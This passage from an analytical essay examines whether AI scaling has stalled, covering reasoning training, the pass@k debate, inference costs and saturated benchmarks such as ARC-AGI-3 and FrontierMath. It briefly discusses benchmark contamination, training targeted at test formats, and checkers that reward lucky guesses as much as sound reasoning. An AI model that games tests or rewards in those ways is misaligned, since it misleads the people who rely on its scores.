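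### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The model combined quick answers with step-by-step reasoning. Many people had expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and were disappointed. Some complaints had little to do with ability, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o at the same time and users who preferred its manner wanted it back.

Critics took GPT-5's reception as more evidence that scaling had stalled. Epoch AI then estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI had published no figure. Epoch AI argued that because of reasoning methods, OpenAI could for the time being gain more by giving a smaller model extra post-training than by pretraining a bigger one. It expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again.

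If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 provides very little evidence about the returns to pretraining. The model didn't have extra compute, so neither its disappointing results nor its successes can be attributed to a larger run. The estimate also affects step 1 of the argument from missing discoveries. Training compute at the frontier did grow enormously, but a critic who judged that growth by OpenAI's flagship model of late 2025 was probably not looking at the company's largest run.

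### Ord's scaling paradox

In January 2025, a few weeks before GPT-4.5 appeared, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the returns to scaling had always been poor. AI had improved remarkably fast as companies scaled it up, even though the scaling laws that inspired them describe a very inefficient process. Ord called this the scaling paradox.

Ord's main evidence is the exponent of about 0.05 in the 2020 law, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable when the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above three. Ord thinks better algorithms don't remove the difficulty. They were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor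 of about three each year, but halving the loss would still take about a million times as much compute.

Ord attributes the enthusiasm to the fact that a large company could afford a run thousands of times bigger than any before it, and a system able to do much of the world's work would be worth the price.

The arithmetic is right, but halving the loss is an odd target. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, most of the loss is irreducible, so no amount of compute could halve it. Halving the reducible part would take roughly 50 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a million-fold. Loss also doesn't directly measure what users notice. By the 2020 law, the 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should have lowered the loss by only about 19%, but hardly anyone who used both models would have described the difference that way.

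Diminishing returns still appear when we measure something more useful. An early report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at how often programs written by AI passed their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. On the same trend, a billion dollars would yield about 80% and a trillion dollars about 90%. But CSET also noted that the best pass rates of the time were higher than these, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. The curve was therefore already wrong as a forecast of AI's abilities when CSET published it.

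### Small errors and long tasks

Sinha and colleagues replied to this kind of pessimism later in 2025, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They argue that tests made of short questions hide progress, because a small gain in accuracy on each step lets a model complete much longer tasks.

The calculation reverses the p^n formula from the discussion of emergent abilities, with p now the chance of getting each step right and errors again assumed to be independent. To find the length of task that a model completes half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and solve for n:

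n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would be barely visible on a benchmark of single steps, but it would turn a model that almost never finishes a 500-step job into one that usually does.

This is a good reason not to treat a flattening benchmark as a flattening of ability, but it doesn't refute Ord's point. When errors are rare, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a task ten times as long requires an error rate ten times lower. If error rates fell only as fast as loss does under the 2020 law, a tenfold reduction would take 10^20 times the compute. If they fell as fast as the part of the loss above the Chinchilla floor, it would take several hundred thousand times the compute. The reply therefore works only if accuracy per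 step improves much faster than loss, and the formula can't show whether it does.

Experiments by Sinha and colleagues support the claim that larger models can carry out longer tasks. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn the prompt named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure meant that the model had carried out a simple instruction badly. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

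The independence assumption failed, though, because accuracy per step dropped as the task went on. The growing length of the text was only part of the reason. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, perhaps because a record full of errors makes further errors a likely continuation. Letting the models reason before each answer largely fixed this, but making them larger did not. The formula therefore overstates how far a model will get if p is estimated from its first few steps.

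Measured task lengths grew quickly in these years, but reasoning training contributed a good deal to this, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much was due to pretraining.

### Data, money and time

Returns to pretraining also depend on having enough text. Hu and Tong reported that models had used up all the world's easily accessible data. According to NDTV, two people told Bloomberg that a shortage of code was one reason Orion was weak at programming.

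In the Chinchilla formula, enlarging the model does not reduce the error from limited data. With the corrected values, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of about 1.89. Using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, would reach about the same loss. A developer that runs out of text can keep improving its models for a while by making them larger, but each further improvement takes more compute.

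The obvious remedy is synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had trained Orion partly on the output of GPT-4 and o1, its first reasoning model, and that an employee worried Orion might resemble those older models in some respects. More than a year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reported that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining.

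Large runs are also slow and risky. Hu and Tong describe runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, suffer hardware failures and may not show how good the model is until they end months later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between a project's start and its release. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases tenfold in about 17 months. If companies started a project ten times larger every 17 months and each took a year longer than the last, they would release the models about 29 months apart. Epoch AI also expects investors to proceed in smaller steps, checking what each generation earns before paying for the next.

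More compute still helps despite these limits, but the next improvement costs more and takes longer to arrive, which makes other ways of spending the money look better.

### Is the age of scaling over?

Sutskever has turned his 2024 remark into a short history of the field. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was "the age of scaling", and now it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The dates are rather loose, since he told Reuters in 2024 that the age of scaling was the 2010s. In both versions, his point is that when everybody can buy a bigger training run, the advantage goes to whoever finds a better method to scale.

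Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research arm of the AI company Cohere, goes further in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain, and points to small recent models that beat much larger old ones. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Llama 3's developers used about 15 trillion training tokens and Falcon's used 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 still needed only about a fifth of Falcon's compute, a large saving in under a year that came from better data and methods.

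Hooker was also on the 12-member panel behind the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. AI100 is a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) says the report credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that the approach is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to matter more.

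This is not a forecast that AI will stall. The last of the AI100 report's 12 main conclusions, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that the next five years should surprise us as much as the previous five if the current pace continues.

Most researchers seem to have doubted for some time that scale alone would be enough. Futurism's *Tip the Scales* reports on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman betting that there is still a new architecture to find that would be as big an advance as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Marcus takes this as a sign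 that insiders are losing faith. It could be, but a person can expect a better design to exist and also think that the present one is still improving.

There is evidence that scaling still works. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". He was promoting his employer's product, and better pretraining does not necessarily mean more compute. Transformer's 2026 assessment is that scaling keeps working so well that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon. The summary of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* opens with the claim that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating.

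The same Stanford institute runs both the index and AI100, and their conclusions conflict less than the headlines suggest. The index measures how well models perform, regardless of how they were improved, while AI100's warning applies to only one way of improving them. To argue from Orion's trouble against near-term AGI, a critic would have to show that the other ways will run out too, and Orion is not evidence of that.

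It is hard for outsiders to tell how much pretraining itself contributed in 2026. Stanford HAI reports that estimated training compute kept rising while published parameter counts stayed near one trillion for three years, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their most compute-intensive models. Training compute can also include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Companies kept building larger runs after GPT-4.5, but no developer has since repeated that public test by scaling up pretraining and releasing the result without reasoning training.

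## 2024 to 2026: training models to reason and letting them think longer

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months before it released GPT-4.5. Further training that rewarded correct answers, together with more time on each question, brought large gains in mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether those gains were the kind of returns to scaling that step 2 of the argument requires.

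### How reasoning training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Training usually starts from a pretrained model, which researchers call the base model, and repeats four steps:

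1. The training program gives the model a problem, such as a competition question in mathematics.
2. The model writes several solutions, often 8 or 16, each with its own reasoning. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
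4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable.

In a widely used version, the size of the adjustment depends on how a solution did compared with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +2.6, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*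 that the model most needs a new approach on these problems.

The model can learn any method that tends to produce right answers, without anyone writing out the reasoning for it to copy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first wasn't working. But the checker grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound argument.

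### Spending compute on each answer

A developer can use inference compute to let a model reason for longer, or to have it attempt a problem repeatedly and then pick one of the answers by a vote or with a second model. Several agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools such as a code editor, can also work on different parts of a job at once.

OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in America. Its earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

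How much extra attempts help depends on how well the best ones can be identified. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more programs than that and had to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with about 156 if it had chosen at random. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection. The model could therefore write programs good enough for a gold medal, but it couldn't reliably identify them without the contest's grader.

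### The o1 chart and o3's results on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's o1 announcement included a chart that many people have since used to estimate the returns to both kinds of compute. One panel plots o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for answering. With compute on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rises fairly steadily in both panels.

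OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders have to estimate the slopes by eye. Each panel seems to cover about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with training compute, or roughly 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in inference compute and 17 for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. In November 2024, the journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter thought the missing numbers were revealing, because a system that beats human experts changes little if a day of its work costs a billion dollars.

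A month later, the non-profit ARC Prize published results that did include costs. The puzzles in its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark require the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models had risen from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported how a preview of o3, o1's successor, scored at two levels of compute.

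| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The higher setting used about 172 times the compute and gained 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. It also roughly halved the share of tasks that o3 failed. ARC Prize's token counts imply about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the comparison measures the return on making more attempts, not on thinking longer in each one. For comparison, a person would solve one of these tasks for about $5.

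Both scores are somewhat weaker evidence of a general skill than they appear. OpenAI had trained this model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Brute-force search programs had also reached as much as 50% years earlier, so a low score from a language model didn't mean that computers couldn't do the puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model, not trained directly on the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the original benchmark at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, but under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

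These figures are now out of date, and ARC Prize already described ARC-AGI-1 as close to saturated when it published the first of them. They are still useful as a public measurement of one model at two very different levels of spending.

### The pass@k dispute

Reasoning training clearly makes models more likely to get the right answer on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

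The main tool in this dispute is a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a base model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. After reasoning training, it has an 80% chance of solving each of six problems and never solves the other four.

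| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99% | 60% |

A user who asks each question once will much prefer the trained model. But the base model can solve four problems that the trained model can't, and it scores higher when both models get nine or more attempts at each problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared base models with versions trained to reason, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During one of their own training runs, the first-try score on the training problems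 rose from 26% to 43%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

The researchers checked whether the base models were guessing, since 256 attempts at a short numerical answer give plenty of chances to be lucky. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 school-level questions that the base model rarely solved, it had produced at least one sound solution to 24. The programming results also suggest that the models were not just guessing, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck. The researchers found that one method, distillation, did raise the whole pass@k curve. In distillation, a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time made existing solutions more likely, and that distillation could add new ones.

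### Evidence that the training adds something

Other researchers replied that reinforcement learning does add new solutions if it continues long enough. The best-known example is the 2025 project ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Cai and colleagues summarise this research as showing that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that pass@k falls because models keep training on problems they can already solve. During training, a model attempts each problem only a few times. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably near one in eight, and it is practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can narrow the range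 of solutions the model tries, which hurts on other problems. In the paper's experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the average first-try score on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so its overall score fell. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The model could learn from these problems because their version gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the group average, so the model learns to avoid the wrong solutions it has tried even when it has found no right one.

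This weakens the case that Yue's team made, since a falling total can hide real gains. But some of the problems that "became solvable" may have been solvable all along, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Chen's team did examine this kind of sampling noise. Their improved training method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems on a 30-problem exam. On two other benchmarks, it roughly matched the base model. All of these results come from models with about 7 billion parameters.

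Cai and colleagues got a larger effect by adding a teacher. They used repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of each model's ability, showed the model a few worked solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models on average, whereas ordinary reasoning training had lowered it by half a point. This mostly fits the earlier finding about distillation, because the new ideas came from the teacher's solutions. It also shows that a few such solutions can be enough for reinforcement learning to start improving a model again.

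Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that the two sides are describing the same process. They trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models' success rate on a chain was close to the product of their success rates on its individual steps, much as in the earlier p^n formula. By that formula, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in about 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it completes them in about 17%. Training that only makes known steps more reliable can therefore make the whole task workable.

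With five steps, the base model's 0.24% success rate means it would probably complete the task at least once in a thousand attempts, which a defender of the first view could cite as evidence that it already has the ability. With 20 steps, the base model would need about 29 billion attempts on average, and the second model about 1,250. At that length, succeeding so rarely is in practice the same as being unable to do the task. It therefore seems reasonable to call the result a new ability in the first of the three senses, a task that goes from failing to working.

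There are hints that this training does more than make models more reliable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features inside a model that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. However, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is still unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way, rather than new combinations of old ones, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. The experiments provide little evidence about the largest models, which have had far more of this training.

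The dispute matters less to the argument from missing discoveries than it first appears. Suppose reasoning training only makes more likely what the base model could already write. That could include an argument nobody has found, since the model's rare outputs are not limited to what people have written before. If it does, raising the odds of that argument from one in a billion to one in a thousand would produce a discovery without creating a new ability in the strict sense.

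### What a gain costs

In October 2025, Toby Ord extended his criticism of scaling to reasoning models, arguing that most of their improvement came from longer thinking. Reinforcement learning made a model somewhat better at a fixed length of answer. Its larger effect was to let the model make good use of a much longer chain of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, which makes every answer more expensive.

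Ord also estimated the returns to reinforcement learning. On the o1 chart, the line for training compute is about half as steep as the line for inference compute. An improvement that takes 100 times the inference compute should therefore take about 100², or 10,000, times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord found this roughly consistent with what OpenAI had shown of o3 and GPT-5. He guessed that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

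Companies could afford such poor returns because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its rivals were not far behind, so gains from reinforcement learning would soon stop being cheap.

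Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with part of this. When a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often seems to use compute more efficiently than further reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points from a chart without numbers. A better training method can also make performance improve faster with compute. In one study of reinforcement learning, at much smaller scales, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had already said that there was no hard information about how much compute o3's reasoning training used. Ord's figure is best read as a rough guess about OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025.

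Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of inference falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that the trend may look better on benchmarks than in real work, because small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle.

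Rising bills can also be misleading because part of the increase in compute per task comes from people giving models larger tasks, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. The post argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from an unsustainable rise in inference spending. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that for the longest tasks frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown.

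High costs matter little for a proof, which a mathematician has to find only once, but they can disqualify a system from counting as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which limits running costs.

### How much of the progress is due to compute

Better methods and more compute both lower the loss, and analysts often compare them by estimating how much compute a better method saves. For pretraining, Ord put the saving at about threefold a year, and Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing compute about fifteenfold a year with no change of method. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of that increase comes from compute and 40% from better methods.

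This split is very rough. It covers only pretraining and assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose the reducible error falls as C^(−0.15) with an old method and as C^(−0.18) with a new one, and the two are equal at some small amount of compute. At ten times that amount, the old method would need about 1.6 times the compute to match the new one. At 10,000 times that amount, it would need about 6.3 times. A researcher testing the idea on a small budget would therefore measure a much smaller saving than a company would get on a large one. In that case, there is no single way to divide the company's gain between the idea and the budget.

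Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting and training on instructions helped only the larger models, so someone who tested these methods only on small models would have dropped them.

Price trends were also mixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Better methods were making existing abilities cheaper, but the paper also found that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models.

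### A new method that needed scale

Reasoning training was a new method, but it probably worked so well because of earlier scaling. Under the advantage formula, a group of attempts that all fail contributes nothing to training. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and nearly all the training on that problem is wasted. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, 57% of the groups will contain a success. Pretraining larger models on more text raised these initial success rates enough for a simple method of trying problems, checking answers and reinforcing successes to work.

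ARC Prize put more weight on the method, writing of o3's scores that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." It concluded that further progress depended on new ideas. GPT-4.5 was weak at mathematics despite its larger pretraining run, which supports the quoted claim. But o3 also needed a strong base model, more training compute and tens of thousands of tokens per attempt. This history fits the weak scaling hypothesis well.

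Steps 1 and 3 of the critic's argument therefore refer to different quantities. The 10,000-fold growth in training compute since 2020 went mostly into pretraining, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems began to use a noticeable share of it only around 2025. When Patel's question was circulating in February 2025, reasoning models had been publicly available for about five months.

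## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks that filled up

Reasoning models raised scores so quickly that many benchmarks became saturated, meaning the top scores were too high to tell the best models apart. People who expect AGI soon often cite this as evidence that models are approaching human ability. A critic can argue that if systems with near-perfect scores had still discovered nothing by 2025, perhaps the scores meant very little. To judge between these views, we need to know why the scores rose.

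### Four causes of a high score

The model may have acquired the general skill the test is meant to measure. If so, it should also do well on unfamiliar tasks that require the same skill in a different format.

Training aimed at that type of task can produce the same score. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer can generate suitable practice tasks or pay a data vendor for them, without seeing the real test. The model then has a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. New questions in the old format won't reveal how narrow it is, because the practice covered that format. Examiners have to change the format to find out.

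Test questions sometimes leak into the training data, and the model memorizes the answers. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some questions secret and comparing the model's scores on the secret and exposed questions.

The last cause is the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what input the model receives, what information it keeps from earlier steps and which tools it can use. To measure the harness's effect, evaluators run one model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness.

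### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize intends its benchmarks to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn anything people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-2 kept the original benchmark's grid-puzzle format but made the puzzles harder. The top score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. Because the format was old and public, the scores alone can't show how much of this rise came from practice with such puzzles. By July 2026, ARC Prize had already moved on to a very different test.

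ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with those people, so trying everything until something works earns a low score.

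The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only 7.8%, and attributes much of the low score to the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it.

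GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in the standard harness and in a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The different sets of games don't explain Astra's lead, since Sol did worse on the unpublished games. Both the model and the harness made a large difference. Better memory roughly tripled Sol's score, but Sol with that memory and Astra without it both scored far below the maximum.

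Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the model with the effect of the harness as well. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

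It is debatable whether the extra memory should count as help. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. But the adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as a human player does, and gives it no information about the games. The higher score is a reasonable measure of what a complete AI system can learn, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports both. In a separate setup, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together because the human testers had no such tools.

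ARC Prize largely accepts that its test measured what it was meant to. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

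### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the research-level part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the problems.

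Leaks were a worry because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers in training, they should have done better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no good evidence of a leak, though with so few problems it could miss a small one. It also can't detect training on similar problems, which would raise both scores.

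Errors in the test distorted the trend more clearly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch AI then corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If none of those 19 could be answered correctly, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would represent about 60% of the problems that had a usable answer. That 60% is an upper limit, since some of the 19 may have had only minor faults. Still, part of the apparent rise from 38% to 97.6% probably came from fixing the test.

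Epoch AI accepts that Tier 4 is saturated. But its problems had answers that their writers already knew, and a model only had to submit the final answer, which it can sometimes find without a full proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, removes both advantages. It uses 68 problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were still open in August 2026, so there were no solutions to leak, and a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem and no human help, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

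The same model therefore scored 97.6% on one research-level test and 3% on another, so a model can nearly max out one test and still fail almost all the problems on a harder one. The 3% isn't an upper limit on what AI can do in mathematics, because people can spend more than $300 on a problem and guide the model.

### Faulty tests in programming

SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. It contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a set of tests checks each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks.

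These faults push scores in opposite directions. A good programmer with no inside knowledge could lose marks on up to 82 of the 500 tasks, about 16%, so progress made without such knowledge would seem to level off well below 100%. A model that remembered the accepted solution could pass the same tasks without programming any better. Readers could therefore mistake a plateau for a halt in progress and a later rise for its return, when neither had happened. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" that September.

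### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since any single test fills up sooner or later, Epoch AI combines many of them into its Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has one overall level of capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from many models' scores on many benchmarks. Suppose four models, each more capable than the last by the same amount, take two tests with the same steepness.

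| | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model 3 | 98% | 50% |
| Model 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

Progress seems to stop after model 2 on the easier test and to start there on the harder one. Because the same models were run on both tests, the index can put the results on one scale and recover the equal steps between models.

GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain close to the average pace of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The units have no natural meaning, so the index can be used to compare rates of progress but not to measure how far away AGI is. The whole index also rises if companies train their models for the types of task that benchmarks contain, and averaging more benchmarks of the same kind won't correct for that.

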